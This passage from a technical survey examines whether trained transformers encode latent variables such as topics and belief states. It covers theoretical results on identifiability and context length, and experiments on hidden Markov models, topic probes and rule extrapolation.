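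Later studies found similar transitions in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports one in both regression and a task based on drawing balls from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied how much of the space of tasks the training set covered. Transformers trained on directions w within a cap of a sphere could solve tasks from the opposite side only if the cap extended to about 120 degrees from its centre, whatever the dimension. Training on many similar tasks may therefore not be enough for a transformer to solve very different ones.

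Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain how a network can miss the optimum. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next of ten symbols depends only on the current one. A network can memorize the K tables of transition probabilities and identify which chain produced a sequence, or it can count the transitions in the sequence. Counting also works for new chains.

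With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned to memorize. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they first learned to count and then drifted towards memorization, so generalization in this range depends on stopping training early enough. Above 7,000, a value obtained by extrapolation, the networks should keep counting however long they are trained. The first threshold depends on which method the network learns faster, and it doubled when learning of the counting method was slowed. The second seems to arise because the network, especially the layer that retrieves the stored tables, can't store enough chains to do better by memorizing.

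These experiments test how networks predict on new tasks. They don't test whether generalizing networks represent human concepts as linear directions.

### Memorized items and concept directions

Memorization shifts last-layer embeddings along concept directions. If a network has memorized that "queen" follows a particular context, it must give "queen" much higher odds than "king" there. By the log-odds formula, the embedding of that context must lie far along g(queen) − g(king), even if the context gives no hint of gender. The direction itself can stay the same, but a probe along it will respond to the memorized token.

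This distortion need not affect other variables. A network could implement the lookup table for the two countries with two coordinates that sum to the log-odds of "king". The first coordinate could be 1.10 for the country that men usually rule and −1.10 for the other, and the second could supply the rest of the log-odds required to predict each context's stored token. A probe on the first coordinate would then assign all eight contexts to the right country, even though the network's predictions would be exactly those of the lookup table. With only two tokens, the diversity condition fails, so the loss doesn't determine whether the network represents the country separately in this way.

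Gibson and colleagues found that, in trained networks, the first layer looked at the previous symbol for both counting and memorizing, but the second layer's role differed. The second layer searched for earlier occurrences of the current symbol when counting, whereas for memorizing it averaged information from the whole sequence into one vector that identified the chain. When the researchers transplanted this vector from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another, the network made predictions for the first chain.

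Linear probes on the vector indicated that it encodes the probability of each stored chain rather than the transition probabilities, so memorization produced a representation organized around the training items. In a simplified network that could only use the averaging method, the same circuit memorized when there were few chains and generalized when there were many, provided that the vector had enough dimensions. Whether memorized text in a large language model shares directions with concepts may similarly depend on the variety of the corpus and the capacity of the network, but results from two-layer networks with ten symbols can't establish this.

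## How much of a latent variable a finite context reveals

Premise 5 of the transfer argument is that the context determines the latent variables that helped to generate the text. This is easy to confuse with the claims that predicting the next token requires a latent variable and that the network encodes it. The table shows how the three claims differ for a network that predicts exactly.

| Latent variable | Does the context determine it? | Does the next token depend on it? | Must the last-layer embedding encode it? |
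|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a long French text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruler's gender after "The ruler of a kingdom is a" | No | Yes | Only its probability |
| Topic of a long article that breaks off after "the United States of" | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Author's blood type | Almost never | Almost never | No |

### What an exact predictor has to represent

A statistic is any summary of the tokens so far. It is predictively sufficient if the next token has the same probabilities given the summary as given the whole context. The last-layer embedding of an exact network is always predictively sufficient, because the network computes its probabilities from that vector alone.

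In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) work out which summaries are sufficient for simple data sources. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random from step to step, and each state has its own token probabilities. The probability distribution over the next hidden state (the belief state) is sufficient for this source. If the tokens are independent draws from one of several possible distributions, the posterior probability of each distribution given the tokens so far is sufficient.

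A similar result holds for a much wider class of data. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its tokens never changes its probability. De Finetti's theorem states that an infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as a two-stage process, which first draws a hidden parameter θ and then draws every token independently given θ:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(θ) p(x₁ | θ) ⋯ p(xₙ | θ) dθ

The sequence has to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. Drawing both balls from an urn with one red and one black ball is exchangeable, but no hidden parameter makes the two draws independent. Dividing the formula for n + 1 tokens by the formula for n gives

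p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ.

An exact predictor therefore gives the same probabilities as someone who infers θ from the context and averages over the remaining uncertainty. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) use this to explain why language models might represent topics. Text isn't exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ in meaning, but they argue that topics depend little on word order and that parts of a text, such as a list of fruits, can be reordered freely. They accept that de Finetti's theorem guarantees nothing for natural text.

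Even for exchangeable data, the next token's probabilities don't always reveal the posterior. Suppose each ruler in a chronicle is independently labeled "king" or "queen", with an unknown share of kings that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next ruler is a king with probability 0.5 both after one king and one queen and after five of each. But five of each is much stronger evidence that the share is near one half, so the chance that the next two rulers are both kings is 0.27, compared with 0.30 after one of each. In a standard transformer, later positions don't use the last-layer vector, so that vector can be identical in both cases without making predictions worse.

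### A document with two possible topics

Suppose a document is equally likely to be about sport or geology, and tokens add an average of 0.05 nats each to the log-odds of the correct topic. The amount varies by token, since "goal" is strong evidence and "the" is almost none.

| Tokens read | Log-odds of the correct topic | Its probability | Remaining entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
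| 5 | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.685 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.269 |
| 500 | 25 | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Premise 5 is false for this topic near the start of the document and true near the end. Training covers every position, so a single network has to handle both cases.

Tracking the topic lowers the loss only slightly. A predictor that always averages the two topics' token probabilities has an excess loss of about a quarter of the evidence per token, or 0.0125 nats. The largest Delphi model's estimated excess loss is 0.63 nats per token, about 50 times as large.

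### Log-posteriors and the correction term

The main theorem of *I Predict Therefore I Am* relates the embedding to the logarithms of such posteriors. Liu and colleagues assume that a combination of discrete latent values, c, generates the context x and the next token y separately, so the context has no further influence on the token once c is known. By Bayes' rule, every possible c then satisfies

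log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

The left side doesn't contain c, so the right side has the same value for every c and can be averaged with any weights. Liu and colleagues use the weights p(c | y), the probabilities of each combination given the token alone. Subtracting the equation for a pivot token y₀ turns the left side into f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Stacking d such equations, with the same matrix L of unembedding differences as in the proof of linear identifiability, gives

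Lᵀ f(x) = D ℓ(x) + b − h(x).

The vector ℓ(x) lists log p(c | x) for every combination c. Each row of D contains the differences p(c | y) − p(c | y₀), and b doesn't depend on the context. For each token, the correction h(x) contains the weighted average of log p(c | x, y) minus the corresponding average for the pivot. Under the diversity condition, Lᵀ is invertible, so without h(x) the embedding would be a linear function of the log-posteriors.

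With h(x) included, the equation holds however ambiguous the context is. To remove the correction, Liu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The context and the next token together almost determine c. The remaining uncertainty, ε, is one minus the probability of the most likely combination, and it goes to zero.
- The chosen tokens carry almost the same information about c. The total variation distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y₀), which is half the sum of their absolute differences, shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|.
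- For every c, log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y₀) differ by at most δ, which also goes to zero.

Each entry of h(x) is then at most about twice the total variation distance times |log ε|, plus δ.

The two-topic document shows a problem with this argument. Suppose "goal" has a probability of 0.02 in texts about sport and 0.01 in texts about geology, and these probabilities are reversed for "rock". The probability of sport is then 2/3 given "goal" and 1/3 given "rock", so D ℓ(x) is one third of the topic's log-odds, and b is zero by symmetry. The table gives the values for a document about sport.

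| Tokens read | True log-odds of "goal" over "rock" | Log-posterior term | Correction | Linear function of the topic's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.0004 | 0.083 |
| 50 | 0.581 | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.566 |
| 500 | 0.693 | 8.333 | 7.640 | 0.667 |

The correction grows as the topic becomes clearer. Each additional token raises the topic's log-odds, but "goal" can never be more than twice as likely as "rock", so the correction has to cancel nearly all of the log-posterior term.

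This example violates the second assumption, because the total variation distance is 1/3. But that assumption holds only if tokens hardly depend on the topic, which also makes D small. If "goal" were only 0.2 per cent more likely in sport than in geology, and "rock" the reverse, the log-posterior term after 500 tokens would be 0.025 and the correction 0.023. Both are more than ten times the true log-odds of 0.002. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ can then magnify the correction again, since unembeddings that produce such small log-odds may be close together.

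The correction is exactly zero if each chosen token can occur with only one combination of latent values. If "goal" never appeared in texts about geology and "rock" never appeared in texts about sport, the log-odds of the two words would follow the topic's log-odds at every context length. Here ε is zero because the next token identifies the topic, even if the context does not.

When tokens depend only moderately on the latent variables, the embedding is closer to a linear function of the posterior probabilities than of their logarithms, as the last column shows. The topic is linearly readable in either case. In long contexts, however, a linear function of log-posteriors would keep moving along the topic direction by the same amount for every token, while a linear function of probabilities would level off. Plotting a probe's score against the number of tokens read would distinguish the two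 in a trained network.

### Evidence about the correction in real models

In one of two indirect checks, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one property, such as singular and plural. They take the accuracy of most probes on held-out pairs as a sign that the correction is small. But in the two-topic example, a simple threshold identifies the topic after 500 tokens even though the correction is then 7.6.

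In the second check, Liu and colleagues scaled the outputs of the 27 probes to add up to 1 and used the result as a stand-in for the posterior. They estimated ε at 0.747, which is the 5 per cent quantile, so the uncertainty is higher in 95 per cent of cases. The theorem requires an ε near zero, though they call 0.747 small. The product of total variation distance and |log ε| was below 0.09 for every concept, mainly because the logarithm of a number near 1 is small. With an ε of 0.001 and the same distances, the product would have reached 2.

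A simulation supports the weaker conclusion that more evidence makes latent variables easier to read, whether the representation follows probabilities or their logarithms. With the number of latent variables fixed, linear classifiers recovered them more accurately as the number of observed variables increased.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem from whole combinations of latent values to separate concepts. For 20 binary concepts, this replaces about a million log-posteriors with 40. The extended theorem requires H(z | x), the joint entropy of the concepts given the context, to be close to zero. According to the paper, the latent variables can be recovered exactly only if this entropy is zero, and only approximately if it is small but nonzero.

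The condition is strict because it covers all concepts together. A hundred independent concepts with 0.01 nats of uncertainty each add up to 1 nat, and a single undecided gender adds 0.69 nats. *Concept Component Analysis* also keeps the assumption that tokens carry nearly the same information about the latent variables, so the problem with small terms remains.

### How well a short window can predict

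A network may predict well even when its context does not determine a latent variable. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a general limit on how much a short context increases loss. The best predictor that uses only the last L tokens has an average loss at most I/L higher than that of the best predictor that uses the whole past. Here I is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future of the sequence, which is the number of nats by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other.

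The proof starts with a predictor that uses only the tokens since the start of a block of L tokens. Its excess loss on each token equals the information that token provides about the past before the block, beyond what the block's earlier tokens already provide. These excess losses sum to at most I over the block, since the block is part of the future. A window of L tokens always reaches back at least to the start of the block, so the window predictor does no worse, and its average excess loss is at most I/L.

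In a hidden Markov model with n states, the past affects the future only through the current state, so I is at most log n. With 1,000 states that is 6.91 nats.

| Window (tokens) | Upper limit on average excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 691 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 |

The limit is the same whether the hidden state changes at every step or never changes. Sharan and colleagues also prove that for some hidden Markov models, no predictor can reduce the context needed for the same error by more than a constant factor.

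The bound assumes that the short-window predictor uses the true probabilities. Estimating them by counting requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the window length. Sharan and colleagues show that, under a conjecture from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can avoid this for every hidden Markov model. A small mutual information I also does not imply that an exact summary of the past is short. Sharan and colleagues cite examples in which the shortest summary sufficient for exact prediction is exponentially longer than I, so predicting almost exactly can take far less memory than predicting exactly.

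### Latent variables that rarely matter

A network can have a small average loss without inferring anything about a latent variable. Suppose a detective novel of 100,000 tokens has eight suspects, and the clues identify the murderer well before the last chapter names them. A network that doesn't use the clues gives each suspect a probability of 1/8 when the name appears, for a loss of log 8, or 2.08 nats. If the name affects no other token, this adds only 0.00002 nats per token to the average loss over the whole book.

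Premise 5 holds here because the context determines who the murderer is. But only one next-token prediction depends on the murderer's identity, so a network with almost no excess loss may never encode it, and a probe for it could fail.

Sharan and colleagues describe their theorem as partly a negative result, because a model can do well on average loss while ignoring long-range structure, even though the main message of a narrative doesn't lie in any one short passage. As alternatives to average loss, they suggest scoring a model only at selected points, as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to less common words.

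### Mutual information in long texts

For natural language, I may not be finite. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) traces this idea to Hilberg (1990), who argued from Claude Shannon's guessing experiments that the entropy of a text grows only as the square root of its length. *L²M* (2025) distinguishes this conjecture from a relaxed version, in which the mutual information between two adjacent passages of length C grows like C^β, with β between 0 and 1.

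Lufkin and colleagues show what follows if the dependencies in text look the same at every scale. Extending the context from C₁ to C₂ then lowers the loss by

K (C₁^−η − C₂^−η), with η = 1 − β,

where K is a constant. Letting C₂ grow without limit shows that a predictor with a window of length L has an excess loss of K L^−η. The fixed bound I/L is empty because I is infinite, but the excess still goes to zero, only more slowly.

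Lufkin and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Chen et al. estimated β at about 0.57 to 0.76 for texts of up to a few thousand characters. The table shows what these values would imply if they held at all lengths.

| Growth of the mutual information | Excess loss, or limit on it | Increase in window length needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, as in a hidden Markov model | At most I/L | 10 times |
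| Logarithmic | K/L | 10 times |
| C^0.57 | K/L^0.43 | About 210 times |
| C^0.76 | K/L^0.24 | About 15,000 times |

The type of growth also limits which latent variables could explain the text. According to earlier work that Lufkin and colleagues cite, logarithmic growth is compatible with a source that has finitely many parameters, such as a document with a fixed list of topics in unknown proportions, but power-law growth is not. If text follows a power law, longer contexts keep revealing new structure and no finite context determines every latent variable. A short context can still determine individual variables. For example, a dozen words are usually enough to identify the language.

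Lufkin and colleagues measured the growth by scoring the same passages with different amounts of preceding text, using four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They found predictive information at every length they measured, in the pattern expected from self-similarity. They estimated this information from the improvement in the models' loss, which they say is not guaranteed to equal or bound the true mutual information. For example, a model that predicts unusually badly without context would make the context appear more informative than it is.

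It is unknown whether the pattern continues indefinitely. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* warns that the apparent scaling of entropy could be an effect of limited text length.

### How much context the models use

A model's effective context length is the distance beyond which earlier text no longer improves its predictions. It can be much shorter than the nominal window, which is the longest input the model accepts.

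In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how four models' loss changed with the number of preceding tokens. On web text, the loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters (roughly 2,000 tokens) with no sign of levelling off, while on poetry it seemed to reach a plateau. In their method, the tokens with the most context also come later in each text, so the loss could fall partly because later passages are easier to predict. Lufkin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the target passage fixed.

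The results establish little about very long windows. One of the four models, Llama 3.2 1B, accepts 128,000 tokens, but the tests used at most 4,096, about 3 per cent of that.

The fall in loss has two possible explanations that matter for premise 5. The next token may depend directly on particular distant words, or the distant words may help identify a latent variable that affects the whole text, as in the two-topic document. Scheibner and colleagues point out that if a shared latent variable explained the whole fall, the text would have to be highly predictable once that variable was known, with an entropy below half a bit per character. They also found that about half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty came from a growing group of tokens that the models predicted almost with certainty. Repeated names and phrases could produce such a group even if the models inferred nothing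 about a topic.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* develops the second explanation. It treats each text as the product of a hidden grammar and attributes the slow fall in loss to remaining uncertainty about that grammar. The resulting formula fits the measurements about equally well over a wide range of values for one of its constants, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

Models also learn to use distant text late in training. Scheibner and colleagues trained one of the four models themselves, with 1.7 billion parameters. Its loss at short context lengths quickly approached its final value, while its loss at long ones fell much more slowly. A model whose training stops early may therefore fail to encode a latent variable that only a long context reveals, even when the text determines it.

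None of these curves can show whether a model uses a particular distant fact, because they average over all tokens. In the detective novel, a direct test would compare the probability the model gives the murderer's name, where the book reveals it, with and without the clues in the context.

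## Experiments on latent variables inside trained transformers

If researchers generate the training text from a hidden Markov model, they can calculate the best prediction for every context and the belief state it is based on. They can then compare both with what a trained network computes, which is impossible for natural text.

### A source with three hidden states

Mess3 is a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state is named here after the token it is most likely to emit. In one common setting, the model stays in the same state at each step with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

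An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters updates a belief η, written as a row of three probabilities, after each letter x:

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

The entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the denominator is the probability of seeing x. The table shows the calculation for the letters A and B.

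| Step | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Multiply by the chance of emitting A | 0.283 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Rescale: belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allow for a change of state | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiply by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Rescale: belief after A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The first change of state leaves the probabilities equal. If the second letter had been another A, the belief in state A would have risen to 0.975.

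Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller triangle near the A corner, where the belief in state A is at least 0.374. B and C do the same near their own corners, which leaves a gap around the centre. The next letter shrinks this whole pattern, including the gap, into one of the three smaller triangles. As sequences get longer, their beliefs approach a fractal made of three distorted copies of itself.

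### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer of width 64 on this source. It has about 140,000 parameters and a context of ten tokens. They trained it on a million batches of 64 newly generated sequences. That is about a thousand times the number of possible ten-letter sequences (59,049), so premise 2 of the transfer argument nearly holds.

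They then fitted a linear regression to predict the three belief probabilities from the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. At the last layer, projecting the 64-dimensional vectors onto a plane reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or 0.0003 after the final normalization. For comparison, always predicting the centre of the triangle gives a squared error of 0.13 per probability after a single letter.

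When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief was paired with which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre, so a linear map can't produce the fractal from just any set of activations. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell along with the validation loss.

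In Mess3, however, each letter's probability of coming next is always 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in that letter's state. The regression therefore can't distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only next-token probabilities. Linear identifiability doesn't quite predict the result either, because it makes the embedding linear in log-odds, which aren't linear in the beliefs. If state C is ruled out, raising the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the log-odds of A over B by 0.78, but raising it from 0.75 to 1 raises them by 1.13. Log-odds for three tokens need only two dimensions, so the other 62 dimensions could hold the beliefs in linear form, but minimizing the loss doesn't require this.

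A second source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are equal, then repeats. The first bit doesn't affect the odds of the second, but a predictor needs it to predict the third. The source has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities, so beliefs can be distinguished from next-token predictions.

No single layer represented these 36 states well, but a regression on the vectors of all layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. Combining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier, and the shuffling control that Shai and colleagues describe is for Mess3, not this process. Even so, the low R² for next-token probabilities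 is evidence that the network kept information that is useful only for later predictions. The final layer can discard this information because predicting the next token exactly doesn't require it.

Optimal prediction doesn't require the geometry to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which predicts the second source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. They therefore regard the linear form as an empirical finding about gradient descent. The theorem behind their hypothesis also covers recurrent networks, which must carry all the information needed for later predictions in one state, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier positions.

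### A different fractal after attention

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before. An attention head combines all positions at once by adding one vector per position, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what a one-layer transformer can then compute. They proposed this sum:

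P(state now) + Σ [P(state now | one letter) − P(state now)]

The sum runs over all letters so far, and each letter adds the correction it would justify if it were the only one known. The table compares the result with the exact belief for two sources, the earlier one and one whose state stays the same with probability 0.7 and emits its own letter with probability 0.6.

| Source and letters | Exact belief (A, B, C) | Parallel sum (A, B, C) |
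|---|---|---|
| Earlier source, A then B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.514, 0.630, −0.145 |
| Second source, A then B | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| Second source, a long run of As | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

The sum overshoots after a run of As because each A adds to it as if the earlier As had not occurred. When the letters are highly informative, the sum can even give a negative "probability", although the network can still use that value as an intermediate result.

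In trained networks, the activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the parallel sum closely when a state emitted its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range. The MLP, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, then reshaped this fractal into the true belief geometry. Piotrowski and colleagues plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variance, sometimes slightly rotated, rather than fitting a regression, which could have imposed the expected shape.

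The formula also predicts how quickly a letter's influence fades. If x is the probability of changing to each other state, the influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, and the trained attention weights followed this rule. When x exceeds one third, the factor is negative and the influence alternates in sign. A single attention head, whose weights can't be negative, then learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. Networks with two heads solved this by giving the heads vectors that point in opposite directions. However, the embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign to the predicted one.

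These networks approached the optimal output without computing each belief from the previous one. The geometry after attention, which the theorems don't constrain, depended on what the architecture can compute in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues studied only single layers in detail, and deeper networks could combine partial updates in other ways.

### Topics and rectangles

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether transformers encode the topics of a document. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mixture of topics and ignores word order, to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each from five topics and a 1,000-word vocabulary. They trained a transformer with about 655,000 parameters to predict the next word, then fitted a linear probe with a softmax output to recover each document's topic mixture.

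The table shows how often each method identified a document's largest topic. The last column is for word vectors trained directly to predict the mixtures.

| Evenness of the mixtures | Probe on the transformer | LDA fitted to the text | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (least even) | 82.8% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| 0.8 | 75.5% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
| 1.0 (most even) | 70.5% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

LDA is an approximate benchmark, because it has to estimate the topics from the text. The probe also succeeded with word vectors, so it might work with any network that keeps words distinguishable. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained five transformers, each on text from a different set of topics, and probed each transformer for all five sets. Accuracy was high only for the topics that had generated the transformer's training text.

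Natural text has no known true topic mixtures, so the probes were trained to predict the mixtures that LDA inferred. With 20 topics, a probe on GPT-2 correctly identified the largest topic in 61 per cent of newsgroup posts, compared with 27 per cent for a GPT-2 with random weights. On Wikipedia articles the figures were 87 and 58 per cent, but the test set had only 60 articles. Llama 2, with over 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2, improved these results by about one percentage point. These probes used the average of all the token vectors in a document, not the vector for a single context.

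*Deep de Finetti* compares 100 positions within the newsgroup posts, but it doesn't vary the length of the documents. The probe was more accurate at positions where GPT-2 predicted the next token better. Regardless of the network, the probe is at a disadvantage at early positions, because the target mixture reflects the whole post.

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* tests the effect of sequence length more directly. Zhang and colleagues drew points at random from one of 784 rectangles on a grid and trained a three-layer transformer to predict the next point. A linear probe for the posterior over rectangles identified the correct rectangle 87.3 per cent of the time after 20 points and 99.5 per cent after 50. On a grid with uneven spacing, accuracy rose from 66 to 88.5 per cent.

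Much of this improvement comes from having more points. If the true rectangle is five units wide, a rectangle that is one unit wider and also contains all the points has 0.026 times the true rectangle's likelihood after 20 points and 0.0001 times after 50. Isolating the network's own shortfall would require comparing the probe's accuracy with that of the exact posterior at each sequence length.

The same paper includes a hidden Markov model with four states and 64 tokens. The probe's most likely next state matched the exact posterior's 90.8 per cent of the time, with a squared error of 0.011. For the state behind the latest token, the match rate was 86.5 per cent and the squared error was 0.066. The error is smaller for the next state partly because the state may change, which makes forecasts vary less than estimates of the current state.

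### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to text from Gemma-2-2B, an open language model. The variable has eight states arranged in a ring and stays in each for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbour. For each state, Jerpelea added a corresponding direction to Gemma's activations during generation, which slightly changed the words it produced. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text for five passes.

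An ideal observer who knows the ring and all of Gemma's probabilities correctly identifies the current state 76.2 per cent of the time. The best linear probe on the trained transformer identified it 57.7 per cent of the time and explained 49 per cent of the variance in the observer's beliefs. The fit is much looser than for Mess3, but the new source is much harder because each token gives only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state, and the transformer had to learn English from the same small corpus. The experiment can't separate limited data, limited capacity and incomplete training as causes of the gap.

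A control network was trained on text with the same eight states, but where each state could jump to any of the other seven. On the ring text it reached 52 per cent accuracy and an R² of 0.41, so most of the readable information comes from recognising each state's effect on the words. The ring-trained network's advantage disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of state, where knowing the ring can't help. This is good evidence that the ring-trained network had also learned the transitions.

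### Language models that read an unfamiliar source

Large language models can also infer a hidden Markov model from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these sources for the study, so those were unlikely to be in the training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

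Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions recovered the belief states with a best-layer R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for every model and source. But on the median source in each family, Qwen3.5-9B was only as accurate as an ideal predictor that sees the last three to five letters. The smallest model often did no better than a predictor that sees one letter, even though probes recovered the belief states from its activations. Recovering a belief state with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model makes full use of it in its output.

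The high R² values are also weaker evidence than they appear. In most families, probes recovered beliefs based on recent letters surprisingly well even when the prompt's letters were independent. The amount by which R² on real sequences exceeded R² on these controls is more convincing, and it varied across sources roughly as the theory predicts.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief component of the activations at the last ten positions with a different belief. In the final third of the layers, this moved the predictions towards those the new belief implies, while substituting a random belief didn't have that effect. Since next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, the intervention may work only by changing the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. The result also applies only to sources selected because the models predict them well.

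### From small sources to natural language

Experiments on processes such as Mess3 show that gradient descent can produce linear belief states when data are plentiful and training comes close to the optimum. They can't show how much of this geometry remains in a language model, because its errors are much larger. The largest Delphi model has an estimated excess loss of 0.63 nats per token, whereas a network that has learned nothing about Mess3 and gives A, B and C equal probabilities has an excess loss of at most 0.41.

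The number of hidden states is another obstacle. A belief over three states fits in two dimensions, but a belief over every combination of many variables needs far more dimensions than a network has. Shai and colleagues accept that a language model would have to compress its beliefs. One way is to store a separate probability for each variable. According to Jerpelea, a 2026 follow-up by Shai and others trained transformers on several hidden Markov models at once, again synthetic, and found that they represented the different variables separately, in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

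For natural text, researchers also have to find the hidden variables. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into directions of which only a few are active at a time, to study Gemma-2-9B. Levinson searched for groups of these directions whose activations fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs over three or four states would.

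The search produced 13 candidates. If a shape encodes a belief, the position within it should predict next-token probabilities better than any single direction does. Five candidates passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples. In the results table, none of the three random groupings passed, although a caption mentions one pass. Steering the model towards a corner of a shape was less informative, because the random groupings scored about as well as most candidates.

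Only one candidate did well on both tests. Its corners seem to correspond to first, second and third person, but the language model that judged the texts couldn't recognise the second-person corner in unaltered text. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The hidden states for English aren't known, so there were no true beliefs to compare the shapes with.

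## Prompts the training data did not cover, and training after pre-training

Premise 6 of the transfer argument is that people use a model on inputs that its training distribution covers, with the weights that the stated objective produced. In practice, users write prompts unlike anything in the corpus, and developers usually change the weights after pre-training.

Contexts that never occur don't affect the population loss, so a network can fit unlimited data perfectly and still predict anything after them. The loss only loosely limits errors after rare contexts. If the average excess loss is ε, the KL divergence after a context with probability π can be as large as ε/π. An excess loss of 0.01 nats therefore allows a divergence of 10,000 nats after a prompt that makes up one in a million contexts.

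### Three kinds of non-identifiability

A property is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe three ways in which this can fail for language models:

- Functional non-identifiability: two models give the same probabilities to every sequence that occurs but continue impossible prompts differently. The KL divergence between them is zero.
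- ε-non-identifiability: the true distribution has some property, but another distribution within a KL divergence of ε lacks it.
- Parameter non-identifiability: two networks compute the same function with different weights, so further training can change them in different ways.

Almost any string could occur somewhere on the web, so the ε version is more relevant to natural text than the functional one. The rearranged four-word network lost its gender direction at a tiny KL divergence. That example depends on improbable next tokens, but improbable prompts can have the same effect.

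### A language with two rules

Artificial languages let us specify exactly which prompts are impossible. Two rules define the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Each string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, and no continuation can repair that, but adding bb would still satisfy the first. Rule extrapolation means completing such a prompt so that it follows the remaining rule.

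Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on all strings of this language up to 256 letters long, then tested them on eight-letter prompts. Only five of the 256 prompts can begin a valid string, so the other 251 have zero probability. They also trained two other versions with extra examples of zero-probability prompts and their completions. The completed strings had unequal numbers of as and bs in the "poisoned" examples and equal numbers in the "helpful" ones.

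| Training | Validation loss | Impossible prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (20 seeds) | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With poisoned examples | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With helpful examples | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are nearly equal, so we can't predict from the loss how a network will respond to these prompts. The extra examples show only that such networks exist, and standard training might never produce them. The score ranged from 33.9 to 62.9 per cent across the 20 standard runs. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this partial success to inductive biases, including those of the optimizer.

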